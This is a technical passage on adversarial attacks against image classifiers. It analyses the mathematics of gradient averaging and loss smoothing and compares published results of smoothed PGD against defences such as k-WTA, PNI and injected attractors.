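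This conclusion doesn't extend to defences such as k-WTA, which was not among the 30 models. For such defences, Scionis and colleagues suggest adding gradient-free attacks. Their method would allow this easily, because it needs only the smallest distance each attack found for each image.

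## Averaging gradients over random perturbations: the mathematics

An attacker who averages the gradients at randomly perturbed copies of an image is estimating the gradient of a smoother loss, whose decision boundary is in a slightly different place from the original's. If the original loss has jumps, the averaged gradients do not account for them.

### Two estimates of the same gradient

Let $\eta$ be a noise vector whose $d$ entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed loss at $x$ is the expected loss at a noisy copy of $x$:

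$$L_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[L(x+\eta)].$$

One way to estimate its gradient uses backpropagation, the usual procedure for computing a network's gradient with one backward pass. If the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients, then

$$\nabla L_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}[\nabla L(x+\eta)] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla L(x+\eta_i).$$

Pintor and colleagues suggested this averaged gradient for FMN. Each copy requires one forward and one backward pass, so 20 copies use 40 queries.

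The other way needs only loss values. Write the expectation as an integral over the noisy copy $y = x + \eta$, where $p_\sigma$ is the density of the noise:

$$L_\sigma(x) = \int L(y)\, p_\sigma(y-x)\, dy.$$

Now $x$ appears only in the density, which is smooth even if $L$ is not. Differentiating the Gaussian density multiplies it by $(y-x)/\sigma^2$, and so

$$\nabla L_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}[L(x+\eta)\,\eta].$$

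Nesterov (2011), in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions*, derives this formula and two variants with the same expected value. One variant replaces $L(x+\eta)$ with $L(x+\eta) - L(x)$, and the other replaces it with $\frac{1}{2}[L(x+\eta) - L(x-\eta)]$. Subtracting $L(x)$ leaves the expected value unchanged because the noise $\eta$ has mean zero, but it gives the estimate a much lower variance.

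Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) give conditions under which the two estimates agree in expectation, in a paper on robot control, *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*. The value-based estimate is unbiased even if the loss has jumps, as long as the loss grows no faster than some polynomial. The averaged gradient also needs the loss to be continuous, with a bounded slope near each point. These conditions allow kinks, so the two estimates agree on an ordinary ReLU network.

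The two estimates differ greatly in accuracy when the input has many values. If the loss is linear with gradient $g$, a single backpropagated gradient is exact, while a single value-based estimate has a typical error of length $\sqrt{d+1}\,\|g\|_2$, or 55 times the gradient's length for a CIFAR-10 image. The attacker would need about 3,000 copies just to make the error as short as the gradient. This agrees with Nesterov's finding for convex functions that methods using only values usually need at most $d$ times as many steps as gradient methods. An attacker who has the gradient of a continuous loss should therefore normally average gradients.

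### The rough example after smoothing

Smoothing corrects the misleading slope in the earlier one-dimensional example, $L(x) = 1 - x + 0.05\sin(100x)$. Averaging a sine wave of frequency $\omega$ over Gaussian noise multiplies its height by $e^{-\omega^2\sigma^2/2}$ and leaves the straight part alone. With $\sigma = 0.03$, the factor is $e^{-4.5} \approx 0.011$, so

$$L_\sigma(x) \approx 1 - x + 0.00056\sin(100x), \qquad L_\sigma'(x) \approx -1 + 0.056\cos(100x).$$

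The slope at the starting point changes from +4 to about −0.94. FMN would now move towards the boundary, and its distance estimate would be $1/0.94 \approx 1.06$ instead of 0.25. The next table shows how the result depends on $\sigma$, and its last column gives the standard deviation of the averaged gradient over repeated draws of 20 copies.

| $\sigma$ | Share of the ripple left | Expected slope at 0 | Distance estimate | Sampling error, 20 copies |
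|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | +4.00 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 61% | +2.03 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 14% | −0.32 | 3.09 | 0.78 |
| 0.03 | 1.1% | −0.94 | 1.06 | 0.79 |
| 0.05 | 0.0004% | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

The smoothed loss falls everywhere once $\sigma$ exceeds about 0.018, which is a little over a quarter of the ripple's wavelength. Below that value, some of the dips that trapped the search remain. At $\sigma = 0.02$, the gradient has the right direction, but the slope is still too shallow near the start, so the distance estimate is three times too large.

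These slopes are expected values, so an attacker with a limited number of copies gets only noisy estimates of them. With $\sigma = 0.03$, a single gradient has a standard deviation of 3.54. Averaging reduces this to 0.79 with 20 copies and 0.35 with 100. The sign is wrong about 44% of the time for a single gradient, 12% for the average of 20 and 0.4% for the average of 100. The noise affects the distance estimate more, because the estimate divides by the gradient. An error of one standard deviation in the average of 20 gives an estimate of either 6.5 or 0.58, depending on the direction of the error.

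In this example the value-based estimate is more accurate. Its standard deviation is 2.04 per copy if the attacker subtracts $L(x)$, because the ripples change the loss far less than they change its slope. Without the subtraction, the standard deviation is 33. More generally, according to Suh and colleagues, the error of the value-based estimate depends on the number of dimensions and the size of the loss, but not on how steep the loss is. With 3,072 dimensions, however, its advantage in accuracy would usually disappear.

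In many dimensions, averaging shrinks the sideways part of a rough gradient. In the earlier example, the sideways part had length 10 and the useful part length 1, so a step made 0.1 of useful progress. If the sideways parts at different copies are independent and average to zero, averaging 16 gradients shortens the sideways part to about 2.5 and raises the useful progress per step to 0.37. Averaging 100 raises it to 0.71. FMN's ℓ2 distance estimate grows by the same factors, but it remains too small because leftover noise lengthens the gradient.

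Smoothing also moves the boundary. The smoothed loss reaches zero at about 1.000, but the nearest misclassified point is at 0.978. An attack that minimised the distance to the smoothed boundary would overstate the true distance by about 2%, however many copies it used. In this example, averaging gives the search a direction but not the boundary's exact location.

### Jumps in the loss

The averaged gradient can fail completely when the loss has jumps. Suppose the loss is a margin that equals 1 for every $x$ below 0.1 and −1 from there on, and the search is at $x = 0$. Every backpropagated gradient is zero, so their average is zero too. But with $\sigma = 0.05$, the smoothed loss has a slope of about −2.16, because some noisy copies land past the step. Suh and colleagues use such a step function as a counterexample and point out that the gradients also have zero variance, so the error can't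 be detected from the sampled gradients.

The value-based estimate detects the step, but only from nearby. The step is two standard deviations away here, so 2.3% of copies land beyond it. With 20 copies, there is a 63% chance that none does. All the loss values are then equal, and the gradient estimate is zero once the attacker has subtracted $L(x)$. With 100 copies, the chance is 10%. If the step were six standard deviations away, only one copy in a billion would reach it. Even a perfect value-based gradient would give a poor distance estimate of about 0.46, because the distance estimate assumes that the loss is linear, and here it is a step.

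When the step goes from a correct answer to a wrong one, the model misclassifies any noisy copy that lands past it. If the model is deterministic, that copy is already an adversarial example, provided it is a valid image. When the input has many dimensions, the copy would usually be much farther from the original than necessary, because the noise changes every input value.

Averaged gradients can also point the wrong way. Suppose the margin is a sawtooth that rises with a slope of 1 but drops by 0.2 at points spaced 0.1 apart. It gains 0.1 and loses 0.2 over each interval, so overall it falls at a rate of 1. Every backpropagated gradient is +1, so the average is also +1, however many perturbed copies the attacker uses. But the smoothed margin with $\sigma = 0.05$ has a slope between −1.03 and −0.97.

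Lee, Yu and Yang (2018), in *Reparameterization Gradient for Non-differentiable Models*, derive the missing part exactly for a problem in statistical inference. In one dimension, the same reasoning gives

$$L_\sigma'(x) = \mathbb{E}[L'(x+\eta)] + \sum_k J_k\, p_\sigma(b_k - x),$$

where $J_k$ is the size of the jump at point $b_k$. In many dimensions, the sum becomes an integral over the surfaces where the loss jumps. In the sawtooth, the jumps contribute about −2, which turns +1 into −1.

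Lee and colleagues show that averaging gradients misses the effect of jumps, which matters even though a noisy copy almost never lands exactly on one. In their one-dimensional example, the averaged gradient at zero is 0, while the true gradient is about −4.2. Their method estimates the missing term by sampling points on the jump surfaces, but it assumes that these are known flat planes. It would be difficult to apply to a k-WTA network, where a jump can occur wherever two values in a layer swap ranks.

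Averaged gradients might mislead an attack on such a network. Yet averaging helped Eustratiadis and colleagues against k-WTA, which suggests that the slopes between jumps contain some useful information. Thermometer encoding is a harder case because its gradient is zero between jumps, so the averaged gradient is also zero.

Replacing each jump with a steep but continuous slope solves the problem only in theory. Suppose the margin in the step example falls from 1 to −1 over a width of 0.001. The averaged gradient now has the right expected value, about −2.16. But with 100 copies, there is a 90% chance that none lands on the slope, which makes the average exactly zero. If one does, the average is −20. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias", meaning that the estimate is right on average over endless repetitions but looks precise and is wrong in almost every real sample.

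### Combining the two estimates

Because the averaged gradient is usually more accurate but misses jumps, researchers in robot control have mixed it with the value-based estimate:

$$\hat g = \alpha\,\hat g_{\text{grad}} + (1-\alpha)\,\hat g_{\text{value}}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{V_{\text{value}}}{V_{\text{value}} + V_{\text{grad}}}.$$

Here $V_{\text{grad}}$ and $V_{\text{value}}$ are the variances of the two estimates, so the less noisy one gets more weight. In the sine example, $\alpha$ would be about 0.25. In the sawtooth, the gradients don't vary, so $\alpha$ is 1 and the mixture uses only the gradient estimate, which points the wrong way.

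Suh and colleagues therefore lower $\alpha$ when the two estimates disagree by more than a set tolerance. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, object that this needs tuning for each task and many samples, because the value-based estimate is so noisy. They propose a test that compares how much the gradients vary with how much the loss values vary. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, it trusts the averaged gradient only if

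$$V_{\nabla} \ge 2(1-c)\,\frac{V_L}{\sigma^2} - 2\|\bar g\|_2^2,$$

where $V_\nabla$ and $V_L$ are the variances of the gradient and the loss across the noisy copies, $\bar g$ is the averaged gradient and $c$ is a constant that they set to 0.3. The idea is that on a smooth function, large variation in the loss that the average slope can't explain must come with variation in the gradient. In the sawtooth with $\sigma = 0.05$, the left side is 0 and the right side about 1.27, so the test correctly rejects the averaged gradient. In the sine example with $\sigma = 0.03$, the left side is 12.5 and the right side about 1.4, so the test accepts it. The test can't detect a step that no copy has crossed.

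On standard robot-control tasks, Onoda and colleagues got strong results by weighting the estimates by variance, with no test for jumps. This may not carry over to image classifiers, which have far more inputs. One of the control problems in the work by Suh and colleagues had 21 adjustable parameters, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. At that size, the value-based estimate is so noisy that weighting by variance would nearly always give it very little weight. For example, if the sideways part of the gradient is ten times the useful part, $\alpha$ is about 0.97. The test's comparison of variances may be more useful to an attacker than the mixture, because it could show that averaged gradients are missing something.

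### Flat regions

Averaging helps in a flat region only if some copies land outside it. In the earlier two-input example, the margin was $0.8 - x_1 - 3\max(x_2 - 0.1, 0)$, and its gradient at (0, 0) was zero in $x_2$ even though $x_2$ can affect the margin. With $\sigma = 0.05$, a copy has a 2.3% chance of raising $x_2$ past 0.1, so the expected gradient for that input is $-3 \times 0.023 \approx -0.07$. The margin has no jumps, so both estimates have this expected value.

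A gradient of −0.07 is more useful in ℓ∞ than in ℓ2. An ℓ2 step would change the first input about 15 times as much as the second, but with large steps in ℓ∞, FMN uses little more than the sign of each gradient entry. It therefore changes both inputs if even one perturbed copy is past the threshold. The chance that at least one copy is past it is 37% with 20 copies and 90% with 100.

The noise must also be large enough to reach the edge of the flat region. Suppose, as before, that dark pixels in the ℓ∞-trained MNIST model have no effect below 0.3. With $\sigma = 0.05$, a black pixel would cross that threshold in one noisy copy in a billion. Raising $\sigma$ to 0.15 increases the chance to 2.3%, but the noise then has an ℓ2 length of about 4.2 over the 784 pixels.

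Noise also pushes some pixel values below 0 or above 1. Gaussian smoothing requires a function defined on the whole space, according to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo. A network can usually process values outside the range from 0 to 1, but its gradient there may be of little use for finding valid images. On MNIST, where nearly every pixel is black or white, about half of the noisy values would fall outside the range.

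### Choosing the noise level

More noise removes more ripples but moves the smoothed loss further from the original. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011) proves bounds on both effects for convex functions whose gradient is never longer than some number $G$:

$$0 \le L_\sigma(x) - L(x) \le G\sigma\sqrt{d}, \qquad \|\nabla L_\sigma(x) - \nabla L_\sigma(z)\|_2 \le \frac{G}{\sigma}\,\|x-z\|_2.$$

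Doubling $\sigma$ halves the bound on how fast the gradient can change but doubles the bound on the error in the loss. The proof also shows that for some functions this trade-off remains for every choice of $\sigma$, whether the noise is Gaussian or uniform over an ℓ2 ball.

A network's loss isn't convex, so smoothing can lower it as well as raise it. Nesterov proves the same bound on the size of the error without assuming convexity, but this bound is often much larger than the actual error. If the gradient changes slowly, the error in the loss is approximately $\sigma^2/2$ times the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each input coordinate, which is much smaller than the bound when $\sigma$ is small.

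The factor $\sqrt{d}$ makes choosing $\sigma$ harder in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, noise with $\sigma = 8/255$ changes each value by about the usual ℓ∞ limit, but its ℓ2 length is about $\sigma\sqrt{d} = 1.74$, over three times the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5. The attacker would be averaging gradients at images much farther from the original than the adversarial example it is looking for. Keeping the noise at length 0.5 would require $\sigma$ to be about 0.009. But only noise along the ripple's direction removes the ripple, and that noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ regardless of $d$. With $\sigma = 0.009$, 67% of the ripple in the sine example would remain, and the slope at the start would still have the wrong sign.

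Long noise vectors are less harmful than their length suggests, because random noise is nearly at right angles to any given direction. Suppose an image is 0.5 from a flat boundary. Noise with $\sigma = 8/255$ moves it towards or away from the boundary by only about 0.03, so virtually every noisy copy stays on the same side. But the copies are about 1.74 from the image, and the gradient there may no longer resemble the gradient near the image. How quickly the gradient changes depends on the model, so an attacker has to find a suitable $\sigma$ by experiment.

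Curvature can also have a large effect when it adds up over thousands of dimensions. Suppose a classifier errs only inside a ball of radius 1 around a point $c$, with margin $L(x) = \|x-c\|_2^2 - 1$. Smoothing adds $d\sigma^2$ to this margin, which is about 3.02 for a CIFAR-10 image with $\sigma = 8/255$. The smoothed margin is therefore never below 2.02, so it has no decision boundary. Its gradient is still $2(x-c)$, the same as the original's. In this artificial case, an attacker would find the error by taking only the direction from the noisy copies, but would never find it by waiting for the smoothed margin to reach zero.

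Eustratiadis and colleagues tried a range of noise levels in their ℓ∞ attacks and chose $\sigma = 0.05$ "for normalized images". With less noise they saw no smoothing effect, and with more noise the copies were too different from the image to be informative. Anyone who reuses this setting needs to know what "normalized" means here. If it means that values run from 0 to 1, the noise has an ℓ2 length of 2.77 on CIFAR-10. If it means that each colour channel is divided by its standard deviation (about 0.25 on this dataset), as some researchers use the word, the length is about 0.7 in the original units.

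### Does the smoothed gradient point to the boundary?

A minimum-norm attack needs a gradient that resembles the one at the boundary, which may be some distance away. In *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021) studied whether averaging gives such a gradient, because the same averaged gradient, called Smooth Gradient, helps explain which parts of an image influenced a classifier. They show that for a network with one ReLU layer, the smoothed gradient at an image approaches the smoothed gradient at the nearest adversarial example as $\sigma$ grows.

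This supports smoothing in principle, but the bound is weak at realistic distances. The two gradients can differ by at most the limit $G/\sigma$ above times the distance between the points. Two vectors of length at most $G$ never differ by more than $2G$ anyway, so the bound adds information only when the points are less than $2\sigma$ apart. With $\sigma = 8/255$, $2\sigma$ is about 0.06, which is about an eighth of the usual ℓ2 limit.

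Measurements by Wang and colleagues also suggest that the gradients of adversarially trained models need less correction from smoothing. They compared the gradient at each CIFAR-10 image with the gradient at the closest adversarial example that any of several attacks found. The average ℓ2 difference was 59.9 for an ordinary model but 1.23 for one trained against ℓ2 perturbations of size 0.5. Part of this gap may arise because robust models have shorter gradients. The attacks also used gradients, so they could have missed closer examples. Still, the result is consistent with the view of Athalye and colleagues that adversarial training does not obfuscate gradients.

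### Averaging over the model's randomness

EoT has a similar formula, with the model's randomness in place of the noise on the input. Let $\theta$ stand for the random numbers that a defence draws during a pass, and $L_\theta$ for the resulting loss. For a defence that transforms its input at random, Athalye and colleagues differentiate the expected output by exchanging the gradient and the expectation:

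$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}_\theta[L_\theta(x)] = \mathbb{E}_\theta[\nabla L_\theta(x)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla L_{\theta_j}(x).$$

Exchanging the gradient and the expectation requires the same kind of continuity as before. EoT does not remove roughness in the expected loss. If a random defence's expected loss were the function in the sine example, EoT with unlimited draws would converge to the correct slope at the starting point, +4, which points away from the boundary.

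For random defences with rough losses, Eustratiadis and colleagues average over both:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla L_{\theta_j}(x+\eta_i).$$

They use $m = n = 16$, so each step needs 256 gradients, or 512 queries.

Splitting the draws in this way is inefficient. Let $A$ be the variance of the gradient between noisy copies and $B$ the variance from the model's randomness at one copy. If the model draws fresh random numbers on every pass, the variance of the combined estimate is

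$$\frac{A}{m} + \frac{B}{mn}.$$

For a fixed total of $mn$ gradients, the error is smallest when $n = 1$, with a new noisy copy for every gradient. Suppose the sine example, whose single-gradient standard deviation was 3.54, also has model noise with a standard deviation of 5. With 256 gradients in total, the error is 0.94 for 16 copies with 16 passes each, and 0.38 for 256 copies with one pass each. Averaging over noisy copies of the input also averages over the model's randomness.

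### The 2022 error bound

Eustratiadis and colleagues support their attack with a theorem about the sampling error. Let $K$ be the most that the loss can change per unit of ℓ2 distance, and let $\hat L_\sigma(x)$ be the average loss over $m$ noisy copies. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-q$,

$$|\hat L_\sigma(x) - L_\sigma(x)| \le K\sigma\sqrt{\frac{4d\ln(1/q)}{m}} + \frac{2K\ln(1/q)}{3m}.$$

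The bound shrinks as $m$ grows, but it is very loose at practical settings. With $d = 3{,}072$, $\sigma = 0.05$, $m = 16$ and $q = 0.05$, it equals about $2.5K$, which is as much as the loss could change if the image moved by 2.5 in ℓ2, five times the usual limit. Reducing the bound to $0.05K$ would take about 37,000 copies.

The proof also has a gap, because it assumes that the image lies within a ball of radius 1 and treats the losses at the noisy copies as staying within a range of width $K$. A uniform mid-grey CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 norm of 27.7. Even for an image inside the ball, the losses may fall outside that range because Gaussian noise is unbounded.

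A standard inequality for Gaussian noise closes the gap and gives a much better result. It requires no limit on the image's size, and the number of dimensions drops out:

$$|\hat L_\sigma(x) - L_\sigma(x)| \le K\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/q)}{m}}.$$

At the same settings this is about $0.034K$, more than 70 times smaller. Sixteen copies can therefore estimate the smoothed loss quite accurately if the loss has no jumps. Neither bound covers k-WTA, one of the defences that Eustratiadis and colleagues attacked, because its loss has jumps and therefore no finite $K$.

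A more serious limitation is that the theorem concerns the value of the loss, while the attack follows its gradient. In the sine example, averaging over 20 copies leaves a sampling error of about 0.01 in the loss and 0.79 in the gradient. An attacker could therefore estimate the smoothed loss to within 1% of the starting margin and still step in the wrong direction one time in eight.

*Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* contains a more relevant bound: the variance of a single gradient at a noisy copy is at most $G^2$. The paper states this for convex functions, but the argument needs only a continuous loss with gradients no longer than $G$. The typical error of an average over $m$ copies is then at most

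$$\frac{G}{\sqrt{m}},$$

whatever the noise level and the number of dimensions. To make this error no longer than the smoothed gradient itself, the attacker needs at most $(G/\|\nabla L_\sigma(x)\|_2)^2$ copies. In the sine example that is about 40, since the steepest slope is 6 and the smoothed slope is 0.94. The number grows with the square of the roughness, so a model whose gradients were ten times as long for the same smoothed slope could need 100 times as many copies.

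## How well loss smoothing works in fixed-budget attacks

All the direct tests of loss smoothing found so far add it to fixed-budget attacks, so their results apply to minimum-norm attacks only by analogy. Smoothed attacks consistently lowered robust accuracy on models with rough or random losses, especially k-WTA networks. But they also used far more computation than the plain attacks, and few of the experiments separate the effect of smoothing from that of the extra computation.

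The analogy holds best for the search direction. PGD in the ℓ∞ norm uses only the sign of each entry of the averaged gradient, so these tests show whether smoothing gives a better direction. They don't show whether smoothing improves FMN's distance estimate or leads to smaller perturbations.

### Smoothed PGD on six defences

Eustratiadis and colleagues ran PGD with and without smoothing at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Four of the six defences they attacked are random. Parametric Noise Injection (PNI) adds Gaussian noise inside the network's layers, and Learn2Perturb (L2P) also learns the noise strength for each parameter. SE-SNN adds learned noise to the second-to-last layer only, and weight-covariance alignment (WCA) uses noise correlated across channels. The two deterministic defences are k-WTA and Anti-Adversaries (AA), which puts an extra layer in front of a trained classifier.

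As described earlier, the smoothed attack uses 16 noisy copies per step, $\sigma = 0.05$ and, on random defences, 16 passes per copy. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks based on ResNet-18.

| Defence | Plain, 10 steps | Smoothed, 10 steps | Plain, 100 steps | Smoothed, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | 49.4% | 34.8% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| L2P | 56.1% | 47.2% | 20.5% | 18.2% |
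| SE-SNN | 39.8% | 21.3% | 13.9% | 12.5% |
| WCA | 61.7% | 53.3% | 58.6% | 37.6% |
| AA | 63.2% | 43.9% | 43.6% | 25.9% |
| k-WTA | 58.0% | 33.1% | 48.2% | 30.7% |

With 100 steps, smoothing lowered robust accuracy by 17 to 21 points on four of the defences. On L2P and SE-SNN the difference was only about two points, because the plain attack did nearly as well.

Eustratiadis and colleagues repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100 and on the larger photographs of Imagenette. They also tried a bigger network, two other gradient-based attacks and ZOO, which estimates gradients from changes in the model's output. Smoothing lowered robust accuracy in all 102 comparisons, by 0.7 to 28.2 percentage points. But smoothed ZOO was still weak, leaving the k-WTA network with 64.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, more than plain PGD did with 10 steps.

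The same four researchers designed both WCA and the smoothed attack. In *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (2020), they tested WCA with a gradient-free attack that changes at most five pixels, and concluded that its robustness did not rely on stochastic gradients. A defence can survive such an attack and still be vulnerable to ℓ∞ attacks, which can change every pixel slightly. Their later smoothed attack cut WCA's robust accuracy from 58.6% to 37.6%.

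### Is the gain only extra computation?

One smoothed step needs 16 gradients on a deterministic model and 256 on a random one, so some of the gain may come from the extra computation. Comparing 10 smoothed steps with 100 plain ones is fairer, since on a deterministic model that is 160 gradients against 100.

On k-WTA, the smoothed attack was clearly stronger, leaving 33.1% robust accuracy compared with 48.2% for the plain attack. Its 60 extra gradients are unlikely to explain this 15-point gap, since going from 10 to 100 plain steps lowered accuracy by only 10 points. On AA, the two attacks practically tied, at 43.9% and 43.6%. Eustratiadis and colleagues tested these two deterministic defences on four combinations of dataset and network, and the smoothed attack was stronger in all eight comparisons except the near-tie on AA.

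The results are more mixed on random defences, even though ten smoothed steps there use 2,560 gradients. The plain attack was stronger on L2P, where 100 plain steps left 20.5% robust accuracy and ten smoothed steps left 47.2%. It was also stronger on PNI and SE-SNN but weaker on WCA. Over all four combinations of dataset and network, smoothing did better in 10 of the 16 comparisons.

More steps can replace averaging when the errors in the gradient are random, because the errors partly cancel across steps. In a deterministic k-WTA network, the error is fixed at each point in input space, which may explain why extra steps were a poor substitute for smoothing.

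The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the random defences after ten steps of PGD, with the two kinds of averaging tested separately. Here, EoT averages over 16 passes at the current image, and smoothing averages over one pass at each of 16 noisy copies.

| Averaging | Gradients per step | PNI | L2P | SE-SNN | WCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50.6% | 58.9% | 46.6% | 72.0% |
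| EoT only | 16 | 49.1% | 54.4% | 39.5% | 58.4% |
| Smoothing only | 16 | 48.7% | 55.0% | 39.7% | 61.1% |
| Both | 256 | 34.8% | 47.2% | 21.3% | 53.3% |

When each attack used 16 gradients, smoothing was no better than EoT. Average robust accuracy was 51.1% with smoothing and 50.4% with EoT. Smoothing's noisy copies also average over the model's randomness, so smoothing should have done better than EoT if the roughness of the expected loss were the main obstacle.

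Using both kinds of averaging worked much better, and Eustratiadis and colleagues conclude that the two are complementary. But the combination used 256 gradients, 16 times as many as either method alone. They also found that neither method alone could match the combination with up to 32 samples, but that is still only an eighth as many gradients. Comparing 256 passes at one point with 256 noisy copies would separate the effect of smoothing from that of a larger sample.

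The number of gradients the plain attack used on random defences is also uncertain, because Eustratiadis and colleagues don't state whether it used EoT. For all four defences, its ten-step results lie between the values without averaging and those with EoT, and are closer to those with EoT. If it used 16 passes per step, 100 plain steps needed 1,600 gradients rather than 100, which is much closer to the smoothed attack's 2,560.

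*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) accounts for the number of queries more carefully, though it covers EoT used by attackers who see only the model's outputs. It compares 1, 5 and 10 samples, both with a fixed budget of 10,000 queries and with that budget multiplied by the number of samples. Under the larger budgets, successful attacks needed many more queries as the number of samples rose, and the relative benefit of adding samples generally shrank.

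Other experiments also showed diminishing returns. Eustratiadis and colleagues saw little improvement beyond 16 samples of each kind. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes an attack that averages over random passes through a substitute model and then tries the resulting images on other models. Five passes worked much better than one, but ten worked only slightly better than five and took far longer. In both EoT studies, averaging removes a model's randomness, so a rough deterministic loss may need a different number of samples.

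### Larger samples against k-winners-take-all

Two other groups attacked k-WTA with much larger samples. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues first ran plain PGD for 400 steps, compared with 40 in the original tests. The loss fluctuated strongly, and the attack did not reliably make progress on average. It seemed to find adversarial examples by chance.

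They then plotted the margin near clean images along a random direction. It stayed roughly constant, jumped, and stayed constant again, even though the input changed by at most 0.1%. A gradient computed on one of these plateaus is valid only there, which explains why 400 steps did not help.

The final attack ran for 100 steps, using 20,000 noisy copies per step with $\sigma = 8/255$. It reduced the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained k-WTA network from 50.0% to 0.16%, and of a k-WTA network without adversarial training from 13.1% to 0%. The adversarially trained network would have been more robust without k-WTA.

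The main text describes this attack as estimating the gradient by finite differences, which use changes in the loss, but the formula in the appendix averages backpropagated gradients at pairs of points on opposite sides of the image. Only an estimate based on loss values accounts for the jumps in the loss. A sample of 20,000 would be large enough for such an estimate, since 10,000 pairs would give a typical error of about 0.55 times the gradient's length on a linear loss with 3,072 inputs. If the formula is correct instead, averaging enough of the slopes on the plateaus must be sufficient to find nearly every adversarial example.

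In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor and colleagues also attacked a k-WTA network, using 100 test images. When they repeated the original PGD evaluation, with 50 steps, robust accuracy was 67%. It fell to 9% after they averaged over 2,000 noisy copies, increased the number of steps and corrected a fault in the implementation.

They made all three changes at once, so the 58-point fall in robust accuracy can't be credited to smoothing alone. PGD wrongly returned its last image even when only an earlier one had fooled the model. This happened on 23% of the images, so keeping the best image would by itself have lowered robust accuracy to 44%. They also ran two versions of APGD without smoothing, which left robust accuracy at 35% and 28%. The smoothed attack fooled the model on 19 more images than the best unsmoothed one. Smoothing probably explains much of that difference, but the attacks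 differ in other ways too.

The next table compares the three sets of results on k-WTA.

| Source | Plain PGD | Smoothed PGD | Noisy copies per step | $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eustratiadis and colleagues | 48.2% | 30.7% | 16 | 0.05 |
| Pintor and colleagues | 67% | 9% | 2,000 | 8/255 |
| *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* | 50.0% | 0.16% | 20,000 | 8/255 |

Robust accuracy fell further with larger samples, but the attacks also differed in other settings, and the networks may have differed. The number of steps probably doesn't explain the weaker result with 16 copies, because going from 10 to 100 smoothed steps lowered accuracy by only 2.4 points. Sixteen copies may be too few for k-WTA, even though Eustratiadis and colleagues found that number sufficient for random defences.

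Large samples take a lot of computation. With 20,000 copies and 100 steps, the attack computes two million gradients for each image. That takes four million queries, compared with 2,000 for a full 1,000-step run of FMN.

*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) describes a grid search, without smoothing, within an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 and along one to six directions at a time. On the k-WTA network, the search found errors that PGD missed in the same region, even with up to 20 restarts. The paper concludes that k-WTA makes adversarial examples harder for gradient-based attacks to find but not rarer. Because the search used ℓ2 distance, this result is also relevant to minimum-norm ℓ2 attacks.

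Pintor and colleagues also used smoothing to attack a defence that applies random geometric transformations to each image. Robust accuracy was 32% under the original attack, 12% under APGD, and 0% under an attack with 200 noisy copies per step. Here too they changed several things at once. The original attack had also found and discarded errors on 33% of the images, although some of those may have been due to chance because the model is random.

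### A defence that resists smoothing

Smoothing had much less effect on one version of a defence designed to mislead gradient-based attacks. The defence, from *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors* (Zhang, Chang and Lee, 2020), adds a second network's output to the classifier's scores. This creates many artificial dips and bumps, called attractors, and nearby gradients point towards them. A detector then rejects images that lie too close to an attractor.

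Zhang and colleagues built two versions. The first has attractors at both a fine and a coarse scale. The second uses a different kind of attractor and disguises the join between the two networks so that an attacker can't separate them. They tried PGD with smoothing, which averages gradients at a few random neighbours, and with momentum, which averages gradients from successive steps. The table shows how often each attack both fooled the classifier and escaped detection.

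| Attack | Two-scale, MNIST | Two-scale, CIFAR-10 | Disguised, MNIST | Disguised, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 0.0% | 0.1% | 24.4% | 2.3% |
| Smoothing | 6.3% | 6.9% | 38.3% | 46.0% |
| Momentum | 17.6% | 22.5% | 36.6% | 44.3% |
| Smoothing and momentum | 20.7% | 24.3% | 39.2% | 46.2% |

On the two-scale version, smoothing raised the success rate only to about 6% or 7%. Momentum did about three times as well without extra gradients, and adding smoothing to it raised the rate by only two or three percentage points. On the disguised version, smoothing did slightly better than momentum.

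The scale of the attractors probably explains the difference. Averaging over a small neighbourhood removes fine ripples but leaves wide dips. The two-scale version uses intervals of 3 and 128, presumably in brightness levels, and gives more weight to the wider one. In the earlier sine example, the noise had to exceed about a quarter of the ripple's wavelength before the smoothed loss fell everywhere. If the same held for the 128-level interval, the attacker would need noise with a standard deviation of about 32 brightness levels, four times the usual ℓ∞ limit. Momentum can average over a longer path because it combines gradients from different stages of the search.

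An attack counts as a success in these figures only if it fools the classifier and escapes the detector. The attacks with smoothing or momentum restarted until they fooled the classifier, so every failure in the last three rows is an image the detector caught. Even plain PGD fooled the two-scale classifier on 94.6% of CIFAR-10 images before detection, so the result is only weak evidence that smoothing fails to find adversarial examples. The comparison with plain PGD is also inexact, because the new attacks changed each pixel by a different amount, while plain PGD changes them all equally.

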